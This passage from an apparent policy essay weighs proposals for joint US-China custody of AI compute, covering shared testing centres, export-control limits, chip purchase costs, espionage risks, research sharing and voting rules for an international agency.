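These announcements cover talks, emergency messages and military decisions, but not shared ownership of data centres. The custody plans described earlier come from researchers outside government.

The two governments would also want different things from custody. China might gain access to better chips than it can now buy, which American export controls exist to prevent. It might value a way to stop American projects even more than the chips. The Center for American Progress suggests that Chinese leaders probably worry more about an American company rushing out an uncontrollable model than about anything their own companies might do. The United States would be giving its rival both chips and a veto over American projects,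 and would want strong evidence that China had no large hidden stock of chips.

A small testing centre would be a more realistic start than a shared training site. State television's September post mentioned "joint testing and possible regulation" of seriously harmful capabilities. A centre that gave Chinese participants no more than the computing power of 700 H100s would stay below the limit in the November rule, though other export controls might still apply. Neither country would gain much by seizing the centre, so it would show little about whether custody could survive a crisis, but it would show whether American and Chinese staff could run a site together.

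### Lead, secrets, property and power

The United States has the most compute, so it would give up the most. An American critic of custody can reasonably ask why the country should accept a balance when it could stay ahead. Defenders can offer the United States most of the votes, as in Intelsat for AGI, or let it keep its existing chips in storage, as in Plan A. Either concession makes the arrangement less balanced and so less attractive to China.

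A better reply is that Washington could get better terms now than after Chinese chip-makers catch up. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy wrote in 2025 that American leverage over chip buyers was probably the greatest it would be for years, which supports this reply if it holds for China too. But Bessent thinks Chinese chip-makers are "probably many years behind", and a government that expects a long lead has less reason to bargain. In 1946 American officials similarly thought the Soviet bomb was many years away, and they were wrong. The reply is therefore most persuasive to leaders who fear losing control of AI more than losing the lead.

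A more practical objection is that a foreign site exposes chips, software and model weights to the host's intelligence services and the site's own staff. Khan's theft from Urenco's subcontractor shows what one employee can take. Brookings suggests deciding separately which kinds of work can safely go to which countries. Governments could keep the newest models at home and run older ones abroad. This would protect secrets but leave the most dangerous part of the stock in the home country, which works against a balance of sites among countries.

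Countries would give up less by sharing research on how to keep AI under control. The Center for American Progress argues that such research gives no lasting competitive advantage, and that a country that hides a good method makes it more likely that someone else will build an uncontrollable system. Some of these methods may also help developers build more capable models, so countries would need to choose carefully which ones to share.

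Private owners pose a problem that the 1946 board hardly faced, because the American government already owned the main atomic plants. At the price assumed above, buying the world's stock of AI chips, equivalent to 17.1 million H100s, would cost about $340 billion. By comparison, some analysts cited by Brookings expect the largest cloud companies to invest more than a trillion dollars in 2027 alone. Companies would also want compensation for buildings and lost profits, which could be worth far more than the hardware.

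An international agency could buy all new chips and let companies keep the ones they already own. At the growth rate assumed earlier, the agency would hold 60 per cent of the world's stock after one year and 84 per cent after two. Companies would strongly oppose losing all future supplies, and the old chips would still be enough for large training runs.

Governments could also compel companies to cooperate without buying them out. Richardson and colleagues describe data centre operators as possible record-keepers and enforcers of government rules, and the June order to Anthropic shows how quickly a company may comply. This is cheaper than custody, but it is a form of national regulation, so it would not provide the warning that a seizure gives.

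Finally, an agency that held most of the world's compute and the best AI model might become as dangerous as the governments it was meant to restrain. Its directors could favour one bloc, as Soviet officials expected the atomic control body to do, or a few employees could copy the model. To reduce this danger, one body could run the buildings and another could issue the licences that keep the chips working, and neither would need to hold the key to the model's weights. Several agencies would be safer still, though they might start to compete.

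Voting rules are a harder choice. If the United States and China had equal votes, neither could use the agency against the other, but they would often disagree. If the chips needed licences that expired, a deadlock over renewal would shut them down. Both governments could probably accept that risk for a small testing centre, but not for data centres their economies relied on.
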